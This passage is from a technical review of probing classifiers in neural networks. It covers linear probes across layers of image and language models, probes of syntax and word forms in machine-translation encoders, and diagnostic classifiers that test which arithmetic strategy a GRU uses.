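The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach. The second, the usable information, is the improvement over the best predictor that receives no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the inequality holds. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, a later layer can have more usable information than an earlier one. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation can learn as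 much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but for any realistic reader, decryption creates usable information.

They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and does not cover usable information.

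The argument depends on the probe reading a whole layer. Probes on language models often read only one word's vector. In most such models, every layer adds information from other words to that vector. The probe's score may therefore rise across layers because the vector contains more information about the label, as well as because the information is easier for the probe to use.

### Random layers on handwritten digits

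The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A linear probe on the raw pixels got 8 per cent of the test images wrong. Probes on the layers of a small, untrained network with random weights got only 2 per cent wrong.

A simple case shows how untrained layers can help. Suppose again that a property holds exactly when two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, which a linear probe on the two numbers cannot detect. Now add a layer with four units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and give them the inputs $x_1 + x_2$, $-x_1 - x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$. The first two outputs add up to $|x_1 + x_2|$ and the last two to $|x_1 - x_2|$. The difference

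$$|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|$$

is positive exactly when the signs agree, and a linear probe can compute it from the four outputs. A random layer won't contain exactly these units, but with enough random units a linear probe can put together a close substitute. In line with this, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) found that random non-linear layers tend to raise linear separability when they have more units than the input has dimensions. Further gains become unlikely once the classes are nearly separable.

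On MNIST, training can account for at most the last two percentage points of probe accuracy. A probe's score on a trained layer is weak evidence of what the network learned unless it is compared with the score on the same layer with random weights. The same problem later arose with untrained sentence encoders.

### ResNet-50 and Inception v3

The two larger networks classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so random guessing is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. In ResNet-50, the probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last probed layer. Alain and Bengio called the decrease almost perfectly monotonic and were surprised enough to suggest that explaining it might reveal something fundamental about deep networks.

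One of the layers probed in Inception v3 has 426,320 features, so a full probe for 1,000 classes would need 426 million weights, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each probe only 1,000 features, picked at random. They acknowledged that this favours small layers, since 1,000 features are a much larger share of 4,000 than of 426,320. They still considered the comparison reasonable because 13 of the 17 probed layers had more than 100,000 features. After two weeks of training, the error again fell smoothly with depth.

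Choosing the units at random may have exaggerated this trend. Each unit in an early layer responds to a small patch of the image, so 1,000 scattered units give a linear classifier mostly disconnected fragments. Losing most of the units probably hurts the classifier less in a late layer, where each unit summarises a much larger area.

Alain and Bengio also inserted the probes at several moments during training. Inception v3 has an auxiliary head, a second classifier on a side branch that helps to train the network. They wanted to know whether its error was lower than the main head's, and it was, but only slightly. All the probes started with an error of 100 per cent, but they had probably not learned anything yet, so this doesn't show that the untrained layers were useless.

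### A network with a dead half

In the last experiment, Alain and Bengio used probes to find a fault. They built a network for MNIST with 128 layers of 128 units each, so deep that it would normally fail to train. They then added a skip connection, a direct link that carries the input past the first half of the layers, and the network trained successfully.

The probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first 64 layers, although their weights weren't zero. Only the second half of the network contributed to the classification, which was not apparent from the falling training loss. The experiment also shows that separability need not rise with depth. On MNIST, the raw pixels are already quite separable, but the first 64 layers lose this separability, and it returns only where the skip connection joins.

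### Reasons to stay with linear probes

Several people had suggested probes with more than one layer. Alain and Bengio thought this was premature, mainly because training such a probe is no longer a convex problem. A multi-layer probe also has hidden features of its own, so one could attach another probe to it, an idea they called convoluted.

They also worried about overfitting. Convexity guarantees that training can find the best fit to the training examples, but that fit may be poor on new ones. When a layer has more features than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on unseen examples is informative.

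*From Edges to Depth* (2026) gives some support to their caution about larger probes. It trained probes on a vision transformer to estimate how far away each part of a scene is. The linear probe had 769 parameters and the MLP probe had 197,000. The MLP could in principle have learned anything the linear probe learned, but it did worse, apparently because it overfitted. The best linear probe had an average error of 0.0875, compared with about 0.107 on a network with random weights. That probe was on layer 8 of 12, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement up to the last layer.

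### Probe scores across depth in later models

Alain and Bengio tested a few networks, each on the classes it was trained to predict. Their finding also holds for language models when they are likewise probed on the task they were trained for. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), is a probe that predicts the model's own next word from an intermediate layer. As *LatentLens* (2026) describes it, the probe replaces a layer's vector $h$ by $h + Wh + b$ and passes the result to the model's own output matrix. It is trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) found that the predictions improve monotonically with depth in recurrent language models, as they do in transformers. The last layer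 is bound to do well because it produces the output that the probe imitates, but that does not guarantee the steady improvement across earlier layers.

Even in image classifiers, probe accuracy may stop improving much well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a 19-layer network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A linear probe on layer 7 already reached 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compress the features until they vary in about as many directions as there are classes. They also trained probes to recognise ten classes from a different dataset. Accuracy on these classes usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell. The compression keeps the network's own classes separable but removes distinctions that another task might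 need.

Language models show a similar pattern when the probe's label differs from the model's own task. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task an intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Not all of these scores come from probes, since clustering works on the vectors directly.

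Skean and colleagues attributed the effect to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next element of a sequence. They also probed five vision transformers on ImageNet, and only the autoregressive one peaked in its middle layers. But Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues pointed out in *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) that the models had already seen ImageNet in training. They probed a non-autoregressive vision transformer on eleven other image tasks, and its last layers did worse the more the new images seemed to differ from the training images. When they trained the whole network further on the new task, the last layer was best again.

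This is good evidence that the match between the probe's task and the network's training matters, because the architecture and the images stayed the same. The measure of difference is less convincing because Odonnat and colleagues inferred it from how well the retrained network did on each dataset, which may also reflect how hard the dataset is.

The advantage of the middle layers can be small. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and nine language models. They also probed several points inside each layer. A transformer layer first mixes information between words and then passes each word's vector through a small feedforward network, with a normalisation step in between that rescales the vector. For four of the language models, the average accuracy on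 24 text classification tasks was:

| Model, per cent correct | Output of the last layer | Output at 60% depth | After normalisation at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Across all nine models, moving from the last layer's output to the output at 60 per cent depth gained only about half a point, and the smallest Llama model lost accuracy. Reading the normalised vector at the same depth gained 2.4 points. Each layer's score therefore depends partly on where in the layer the researcher attaches the probe.

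The layer where a probe works best also depends on the property being probed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises true statements with 94 per cent accuracy from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes predicted how much text a model had still to write. Most of the drop in their error came in the middle third of the network, after which the error levelled off. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on most types of text task rise, drop in the middle layers and then recover. They peaked in the last few layers, though not reliably in the final one.

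The exact layer where a probe scores best often means little. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the ethical framework behind a model's reasoning and found that the best layer was layer 63 of 81 in one model and layer 17 of 81 in another. But in the first model, 26 layers scored almost as well as the best one.

A drop in probe accuracy in the last layers doesn't show that the information is gone. *Where meaning lives* (2026) found that final layers were rarely best for predicting psychological properties of words, and interpreted this as the information becoming harder for a linear probe to reach, not disappearing, a distinction Alain and Bengio had also drawn. Making a layer as separable as possible isn't always an advantage. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* trained image networks one layer at a time. When each layer had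 to suit a linear classifier, separability rose fastest at first but ended lower than when each layer had to suit a small multi-layer network.

Engineers have used such curves to shrink models. In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained probes on each layer of two language models to predict simple features of program code, and discarded the layers above the best-scoring one. They then trained the shortened models to detect security flaws. Removing 8 of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of Gemma's 18 did not reduce precision. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues call their classifiers linear probes, but the classifiers are MLPs.

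## Syntax and word forms in translation encoders, 2016 and 2017

Machine translation was a natural place to look for grammar that a network had learned without being taught. Older statistical systems had separate components for choosing words, reordering them, inflecting them and keeping the output fluent. For more than a decade, researchers also built systems that translated using syntactic trees, which worked notably well for languages such as Chinese and German, whose sentence structure differs from that of English. Neural systems replaced these components with one encoder and one decoder trained on pairs of sentences. Neural systems overtook the best syntax-based systems in the translation competitions of 2016, as Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) recount in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*.

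According to human evaluations, part of the improvement came from better inflection and better handling of relations between distant words. Either the networks had learned a good deal of grammar from the sentence pairs, or good translation needs less grammar than researchers had assumed. Researchers could use probes to find out which was true.

### Voice, tense and the outline of a sentence

In November 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight published *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* They trained LSTM networks that represent each sentence as a single embedding to translate English into French and into German. For comparison, they trained one autoencoder on English sentences and another on English sentences with the words in random order. They also trained a network to turn sentences into parse trees, to show how well the same kind of network can do when it is trained on grammar.

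Three of their labels describe the whole sentence: its voice (active or passive), the tense of its main verb, and its top-level sequence, meaning the series of phrases directly below the sentence node in the parse tree. For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The probe assigned each sentence to one of the 19 most common sequences or to a twentieth class for all the others. Two more labels give each word's part of speech and the smallest phrase that contains it.

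The probes were logistic regressions. Shi and colleagues trained each voice probe on 9,000 sentences to predict whether a sentence was active or passive, then tested it on another 1,000. Always answering "active" was right 82.8 per cent of the time. The probe on the English-to-French encoder reached 92.8 per cent, and the probe on the autoencoder reached 82.7 per cent.

The autoencoder reproduced its input almost perfectly, so its vectors must have contained enough information to tell an active sentence from a passive one, but the linear probe could not recover this distinction. Shi and colleagues therefore described the translation encoder as storing voice in an easily accessible way. The difference may arise because a network can copy a sentence without identifying who is acting on whom, while translating it into French often requires that information.

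They also found that the encoder's lower layer was better for predicting labels of single words and the upper layer for predicting labels that depend on the whole sentence.

### Writing a parse tree from a frozen encoder

Voice and tense are single facts about a sentence. To test for its full structure, Shi and colleagues froze each encoder, discarded its decoder and trained a new decoder to write the parse tree of the sentence. A parse tree groups words into nested phrases, and one can write it as a string of brackets. For "the dog barked", the string is

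$$(\mathrm{S}\ (\mathrm{NP}\ \mathrm{DT}\ \mathrm{NN})\ (\mathrm{VP}\ \mathrm{VBD}))$$

This string describes a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP), which contains a determiner and a noun, and a verb phrase (VP), which contains a past-tense verb. It leaves out the words, so the decoder only has to produce the structure.

The new decoder is in effect a much more powerful probe than logistic regression. Training on many trees teaches it what English trees usually look like, so it can produce a plausible tree even from a poor embedding. Adi and colleagues suspected something similar of their autoencoder's decoder, which could fill in many words by itself. It is therefore hard to interpret the quality of one encoder's trees without comparing them with another's.

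The trees from the two translation encoders were much closer to the correct trees than those from the autoencoders, but less accurate than those from the network trained to parse from the start. Shi and colleagues concluded that the translation encoders capture both local and global syntax but miss much of the deeper structural detail.

### Word forms and spelling

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) moved from sentences to the forms of single words. Their translation networks used attention, which at each step gives the decoder a weighted average of the encoder's states for all the words. The encoder therefore does not have to compress the sentence into one vector, and each word has its own state to probe.

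The networks had two LSTM layers and were trained on transcripts of TED talks. The probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, predicted either a word's part of speech or its full morphological tag. The full tag for the German verb "empfängt" ("receives"), for example, marks it as a finite verb in the third person singular, present tense and indicative mood. The Arabic data had 1,969 different full tags.

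Languages with many word forms are difficult for a network that learns a separate vector for each form, because most forms are rare. The 2019 study cites a search for the Czech word for "kneecap", which found only one of its forms in 50,000 sentence pairs and needed 50 million to find them all. Belinkov and colleagues compared networks of this type with networks that build each word's vector from its characters. For Arabic-to-English translation, the results were:

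| Arabic to English | Word vectors | Vectors built from characters |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, per cent correct | 80.3 | 93.7 |
| Full morphological tag, per cent correct | 67.7 | 81.7 |
| Translation quality (BLEU) | 24.7 | 28.4 |

The advantage was largest for rare words. With the Arabic-to-Hebrew encoder, using characters raised part-of-speech accuracy by 14 points overall and by 38 points for words the probe had not seen in training. Arabic attaches the definite article to the noun as the prefix "al-" and marks many plurals with a suffix, so much of the tag can be inferred from the spelling. Character-based encoders therefore score high partly because they preserve information about spelling.

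### Probing the wrong word

In the first version of the same paper, Belinkov and colleagues reported that probes on the decoder's states identified only 44 per cent of parts of speech in Arabic, and concluded that the decoder learns little about word forms. In the revised version, they corrected the figure to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.6 per cent for the encoder of the reverse system. The old figure reappears in an appendix as the accuracy of predicting the next word's tag from the current word's state, so the original experiment had apparently paired each state with the wrong label.

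The output layer computes its scores for the next word from the same state the probe uses, so that state contains whatever information the network has about the word at this point. The probe's low score for the next word means that it failed to turn this information into a part of speech. This calls for caution about Belinkov and colleagues' interpretation of the score, which was that most of the prediction happens in the output layer.

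### Which layer holds what

Belinkov and colleagues found that classifiers predicted part of speech more accurately from the first encoder layer than from the second, although adding the second layer improved the translations. They suggested that lower layers represent the structure of words and higher layers their meaning. The differences in accuracy were often small. With word-based encoders, accuracy fell from 93.6 per cent on the first layer to 93.5 on the second for German, from 95.1 to 94.6 for French, and from 77.0 to 75.7 for Czech.

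To test the part about meaning, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) used 66 semantic tags in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, first presented in 2017. These tags make distinctions that part-of-speech tags do not. "Herself" is a pronoun in both "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", but it refers back to Sarah in the first sentence and adds emphasis in the second. A translator into Spanish needs a different word for each.

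The encoders now had four layers and read English sentences from United Nations documents. Some read from left to right only. Others were bidirectional, so they also read the sentences backwards. Averaged over five target languages, the accuracies were:

| Per cent correct | Word vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, left to right | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
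| Part of speech, bidirectional | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Semantic tag, left to right | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Semantic tag, bidirectional | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first layer, where the vector first includes information about other words. After that, part-of-speech accuracy stays level or falls slightly, while semantic tagging accuracy rises by about half a point. This semantic gain from layer 1 to layer 4 was statistically significant for four of the five target languages, but it is weak evidence that meaning is represented in higher layers than word structure.

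The largest improvement in tagging from layer 1 to layer 4 was on discourse relations, which usually depend on a wide stretch of the sentence. In a sentence about rebel groups who "would not sign and insisted on changes", the probe on layer 4 correctly tagged "and" as joining clauses, while the probe on layer 1 tagged it as joining shorter expressions. The one clear exception was the modality tag, where layer 1 did better. This tag covers a few mostly unambiguous words, such as "must", "may" and "not", which a probe can memorise.

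In the 2019 study, Belinkov and colleagues repeated the work with linear probes and added labels for the relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject. They again reported word forms and local relations in the lower layers, and word meaning and long-range relations in the higher ones.

### A lookup table as the baseline

The word "learned" in these papers depends on what a probe could have scored without any help from the encoder's handling of context. Shi and colleagues compared their probes with the most common label overall. For words, this baseline is very weak. With $w$ for a word and $z$ for its tag, the two obvious baselines are

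$$B_{\text{overall}} = \max_z P(z), \qquad B_{\text{word}} = \sum_w P(w)\, \max_z P(z \mid w)$$

The first baseline gives every word the same tag. The second looks up each word's most frequent tag, which Köhn had used as the upper limit for vectors of single words. A probe on an encoder's states has to beat the second baseline to provide evidence that the states encode more than the identity of the word.

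In the study of semantic tags, Belinkov and colleagues pointed out that their own earlier paper and Shi and colleagues had both used the weak baseline. On their English data, the lookup table was 91.95 per cent accurate on part of speech, about the same as the left-to-right encoder at 92.0. On semantic tags it reached 82.0 per cent, clearly below the encoder's 88. The bidirectional encoder beat the table on part of speech by about a point, probably because the words that follow help to identify the part of speech of words like "put" or "run".

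The margin was wider in the 2019 study, which used character-based bidirectional encoders and gave the probe all the layers at once. For English, the probe reached 95.8 per cent against 90.1 for the lookup table, and for German 94.0 against 88.4. Some of this margin may come from word endings rather than context, since a character-based encoder can use the ending of a new word, while the table has no entry for it.

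### From a predictable tag to knowledge of syntax

A probe can also score well by memorizing words that appear in both its training and its test data. If the task is to predict tense, and "said" is the main verb of many sentences, the probe can learn to label sentences containing "said" as "past" and classify those in the test data correctly. This only requires the embedding to record which words occurred, which even an average of word vectors does.

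Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, measured how accurate a probe can be by memorizing words. They randomly split the French words in a translation network's vocabulary into two halves and gave each half a different label, so a probe could only learn which word had which label. A linear probe on the word vectors predicted the label with 86 per cent accuracy, and a non-linear probe with 98 per cent. When they repeated their experiments on gender, number and tense with no word in both the training and the test data, the accuracy of the probes on word vectors fell to the majority baseline.

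The probes on the encoder's top layer stayed above the baseline on all three. This is some of the best evidence from the period that translation encoders derive grammatical properties, because the probes could not have memorised the words. In "les arbres sont hauts" ("the trees are high"), the article, verb and adjective all show that "arbres" is plural, and the encoder evidently combines such clues.

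Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues raised the same concern about Shi and colleagues' 2016 study in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (2018). They wrote that it was unclear whether the study had controlled for overlapping words or sentence length. Length matters because sentences with more top-level phrases also tend to have more words, and LSTM embeddings encode length well. They therefore redesigned the tense task so that no main verb appears in both training and test data, and kept the top-level sequence task but with ten times as many sentences.

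Sentence length is a smaller problem than the words themselves. On the new version of the top-level task, a classifier given only the number of words was right 9 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. A classifier given only which words occurred was right 42 per cent of the time.

The autoencoder in the study by Shi and colleagues served as a partial control for wording and length. It read the same sentences as the translation encoder, but its vectors gave the probe no advantage on voice. Length cannot explain the translation encoder's ten-point lead, since autoencoders typically record length better than translation encoders do. In tests by Conneau and colleagues, the autoencoder scored 99 per cent on length and the translation encoder scored 84 per cent.

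Overlapping words are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the same tests, a probe could identify which of a thousand words a sentence contained 56 per cent of the time using an English-to-French encoder's output, but only 23 per cent of the time using an autoencoder's. If the encoders of 2016 differed in the same way, words such as "was" and "by" were easier to recover from the translation encoder. A linear probe could have used those words to detect passives even if the encoder kept no record of the sentence's structure.

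This objection applies less strongly to the parse trees, because a list of words does not determine how phrases nest. Still, a trained decoder can guess much of a tree from the words. The evidence from 2016 therefore supports the claim that translation makes grammatical information more accessible than copying does. It is weaker evidence that the encoder builds anything like a parse, and it does not show whether the translation decoder relies on this information.

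### Does the target language matter?

If a translation encoder learns grammar because translation requires it, what it learns might depend on the target language. Belinkov and colleagues tested this in the morphology study by translating the same Arabic sentences into English, German and Hebrew. They expected the encoder to learn more about inflection when the target language had rich inflection, but the probes did best on the encoder trained with English, then German, then Hebrew.

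Translation into English may produce better representations because English is easier to translate into and better translation models have better representations. But an Arabic autoencoder had by far the highest BLEU score and worse representations for both kinds of tag. The pattern was the same for German sentences, where the probe identified 93.5 per cent of parts of speech when the encoder had been trained to translate into English, 92.7 per cent when trained to translate into Arabic, and 89.3 per cent when trained to copy. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that higher output quality improves representations only when the network is translating rather than memorising.

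Much of the effect disappeared with more data. In the later study, with two million sentence pairs, scores for most target languages differed by about half a point. When Belinkov and colleagues cut the data to 200,000 pairs, part-of-speech scores again varied more, from 87.4 per cent with Chinese to 90.0 with Spanish.

Bisazza and Tump found that how well the encoder captured gender did depend heavily on the target language. Nouns have a gender in French, Italian and German, but Italian nouns often share the gender of their French equivalents, while German nouns mostly don't. The word for "apple", for example, is feminine in French and Italian but masculine in German. Probes recovered French gender best from the encoder trained to translate into Italian, less well from the one for German, and worst from the one for English, which barely marks gender.

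They then replaced all the gendered words in the Italian data with their masculine forms and trained a new network. BLEU rose slightly, from 32.6 to 33.2, but the probe's accuracy on French gender fell sharply. The encoder therefore kept gender in a form the probe could read mainly when the translation had to express it, and the similarity of French and Italian was not enough on its own. Because the experiment changed only what the network had to produce, it is a stronger test of the link between a task and a representation than a comparison of three natural languages.

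Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, ran a broader test of sentence structure. Using about 11 million United Nations sentences, they trained encoders to translate English into Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and also trained an English autoencoder. MLP probes used the top layer's state after each word to predict the word's part of speech and the labels of the three phrases above it in the parse tree. In "the dog barked", for example, the parent of "dog" is a noun phrase and its grandparent is the whole sentence.

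The lookup table was the baseline. On part of speech, all the encoders scored slightly below it. On the three phrase labels, every translation encoder beat it, but the autoencoder did not do so consistently. The five translation encoders differed by less than two points on each phrase label, although their BLEU scores ranged from 25 for Chinese to 56 for Spanish. The same labels were easy or hard for all five, with correlations above 0.98 between any two target languages.

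To see what was missing, Chang and Rafferty examined the 50 sentences with the best predictions and the 50 with the worst. Sixteen of the worst left out a form of "to be" that would have marked the structure, as in "He pronounced the homework finished" (omitting "was") or "Grant, the star baker" (omitting "who is"). None of the best contained either construction. Six embedded clauses in the best sentences lacked an introductory "that", but five of them followed a verb that usually introduces a clause, so the verb was a clue. Infinitives with "to" appeared in 26 of the best sentences and 5 of the worst. Chang and Rafferty concluded that the encoders rely on explicit markers.

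The worst sentences were also longer, averaging 22 words against 9, so they had more room for constructions of every kind. Length could explain some of the missing words, but it cannot explain why infinitives were more common in the short sentences. That pattern fits the idea that explicit markers help.

Some of the close agreement between target languages probably comes from the LSTM, or from having to predict a phrase before the sentence is finished. It may not mean that every translation needs the same syntax. Chang and Rafferty trained LSTMs of the same design to predict the phrase labels directly, without translating. Sentence by sentence, the accuracy of these LSTMs on the highest phrase label correlated at 0.84 with that of the translation encoders. A conventional parser based on an explicit grammar was less accurate overall but often did well on sentences that the networks handled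 poorly.

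## Diagnostic classifiers on networks that do arithmetic, 2016 to 2018

The probes on translation encoders tested for labels devised by linguists, such as parts of speech. A network might translate well without computing any of these labels, and nobody can say in advance what its state should contain after a given word. Veldhoen and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks on a language of bracketed sums, in which the meaning of every sentence is a number. Any procedure for calculating such a sum gives an exact value at every step, and a probe can test for that value in the network's state after each word.

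### A language of bracketed sums

The vocabulary consists of words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and the two brackets. Each operation has its own pair of brackets. For example, the sentence "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" means 2. The length of an expression is the number of numerals in it. An expression with nine numerals also has eight operators and sixteen brackets, for a total of 33 words.

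The language has no ambiguous words, idioms or irregular forms, but the meaning of an expression depends on its structure. For example, (8 − (5 − 2)) is 5 and ((8 − 5) − 2) is 1, although the numerals and operators come in the same order. Hupkes (2020) continued this work in a doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, and argued for starting with an artificial language because success on natural text may come from a shortcut that ignores structure. Ettinger and colleagues had given much the same reason for their constructed sentences.

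For the journal version of the study, Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units and two-dimensional word vectors. After the last word, a linear layer turned the hidden state into a single number, and training reduced the squared difference between this number and the correct answer. The networks received the brackets as ordinary words and had no other information about structure. The training data consisted of 3,000 random expressions at each of five lengths (1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 numerals). The test covered all lengths up to 9, including 3, 6, 8 and 9, which were not in the training data.

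Most of the GRUs generalized well to the new lengths, and their error grew slowly as the expressions got longer. Three of the simple recurrent networks failed even on expressions with three numerals, and it was unclear to what extent the other 17 had learned to use the brackets. In a short conference version from the same year, Hupkes and colleagues wrote that simple recurrent networks cannot find a general solution, but experiments with one network size and one training method cannot establish that.

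The best GRU's errors depended on the shape of an expression as well as its length. In a fully left-branching expression, such as ((((3 − 1) + 5) − 4) − 2), all the brackets open at the start. In a fully right-branching one, such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 − 3)))), they all close at the end. The GRU made much larger errors on right-branching expressions than on left-branching ones of the same length.

### Two strategies, step by step

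Veldhoen and colleagues considered two procedures that read an expression from left to right. Both use a stack, a list in which the last item stored is the first removed.

The recursive strategy finishes each inner bracket before it returns to the outer one:

1. At an opening bracket, store the current result and the current operator on the stack, and start again from 0 with "plus".
2. At a numeral, add it to the current result or subtract it, depending on the operator.
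3. At a closing bracket, take back the last stored result and operator, and use them to combine the stored result with the result of the bracket.

The cumulative strategy, which the workshop paper called "incremental", keeps one running total for the whole expression and never puts a number aside. It needs to know whether the next numeral should raise or lower the total, and this setting is called the mode:

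1. At an opening bracket, store the current mode on the stack.
2. At a minus sign, reverse the mode. At a plus sign, leave it alone.
3. At a numeral, add it to the total or subtract it, depending on the mode.
4. At a closing bracket, take back the last stored mode.

For the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies hold these values after each word:

| Word | Recursive: current result | Recursive: stored results | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: mode |
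|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | + |

After the word "3", the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the bracket (2 − 3). The cumulative strategy holds 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3. It adds the 3 because the two minus signs before it cancel. At the 7, the recursive result becomes −1 + 7 = 6, while the cumulative total becomes 6 − 7 = −1, already the final answer. The recursive strategy reaches −1 one word later, at the closing bracket, when it subtracts its 6 from the stored 5.

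The cumulative total also has a simple formula. Let $n_i$ be the $i$-th numeral, and let $m_i$ be the number of minus signs that have this numeral on their right-hand side, either directly or inside a bracket. After $k$ numerals the total is

$$c_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (-1)^{m_i}\, n_i$$

In the example, one minus sign applies to the 2, two to the 3 and one to the 7, so the expression equals 5 − 2 + 3 − 7 = −1.

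### From plots of single units to targets for every word

Hupkes and colleagues also studied a type of network that they could understand from plots alone. A recursive neural network receives the bracket structure along with the words and applies one small function to each bracket in turn, from the inside out. It therefore follows the recursive strategy by construction, and the researchers only had to find out how the function works. The vectors had two dimensions, so they could plot every step. Six of the eight networks of this type judged which of two expressions was larger, or whether they were equal, with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy.

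The GRU has 15 dimensions, and nothing in its design determines which operation it carries out at which word. The first analysis followed the approach of Karpathy and colleagues, plotting each hidden unit's activation as the best GRU read three expressions. Two units changed sharply whenever the cumulative mode switched from plus to minus, but only one of them clearly influenced the output, and the other had hardly any effect. A third unit seemed to respond to minus signs but apparently did other things too, and a fourth might have marked the part of the expression that a minus sign applies to.

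These observations suggested hypotheses but could not settle them. Nobody can check thousands of expressions by eye, and the plots don't measure how closely a unit tracks the mode. They also miss distributed representations, which Elman had warned about, and units with more than one function.

The diagnostic classifier takes the whole hidden state as input instead. Each strategy gives a value after each word, and these values become the labels. Under the recursive strategy, the labels for the example are the numbers in the second column of the table: 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 2, 2, −1 and so on. A linear model then learns to predict each label from the hidden state of the trained GRU.

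Diagnostic classifiers were trained on three tasks: predicting the recursive result, the cumulative total and the cumulative mode. Only the mode task is classification in the usual sense, because the mode has two values, while the result and the total are predicted as numbers. An expression with nine numerals supplies 33 labelled states for each task.

Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear model so that the classifier would only read out information the network had already computed. This suits the hidden state, which the network's own output layer also reads linearly. The gate values of a GRU, however, take effect only through a multiplication and a non-linear function, so a classifier for the gates might have to be non-linear too. Hupkes and colleagues warned that such a classifier could infer features that the network does not use, as an artefact of projecting two-dimensional word vectors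 into a space with many more dimensions.

### How well each strategy fitted

The cumulative strategy fitted much better. On 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, the correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive result. The classifier for the mode was right 98 to 100 per cent of the time on expressions with up to five numerals, and 93 per cent on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU was unlikely to be using a fully recursive strategy with a stack of intermediate results.

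A correlation ignores scale, so a predicted curve with half the correct height could still score 1. The figure of 0.95 shows that the predictions rise and fall with the running total, but they may still be far from it. The 0.52 doesn't mean that the network is partly recursive, because the targets for the two strategies overlap. In a fully left-branching expression, they are identical after every word because all the brackets open before the first numeral. The recursive strategy therefore stores only zeros, and adding them back at the closing brackets changes nothing.

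Left-branching expressions therefore cannot help decide between the two results, and the classifiers for the cumulative strategy did best on them. These classifiers did poorly on right-branching expressions, where the strategies differ. The evidence for the cumulative strategy comes mainly from expressions of mixed shape, which make up most of a random sample of expressions with nine numerals.

Veldhoen and colleagues considered the poor fit on right-branching expressions consistent with their hypothesis, because a network can process left-branching expressions locally, whereas right-branching ones burden the stack. In the journal version, Hupkes and colleagues called the poor fit inconsistent with the cumulative strategy. The second reading is correct for the algorithm as they wrote it, because in a right-branching expression the cumulative strategy retrieves its stored modes only after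 the last numeral, when nothing remains to be added. The recursive strategy, which they rejected, has to store every earlier number until the end, so the network's difficulties here look more like those of that strategy.

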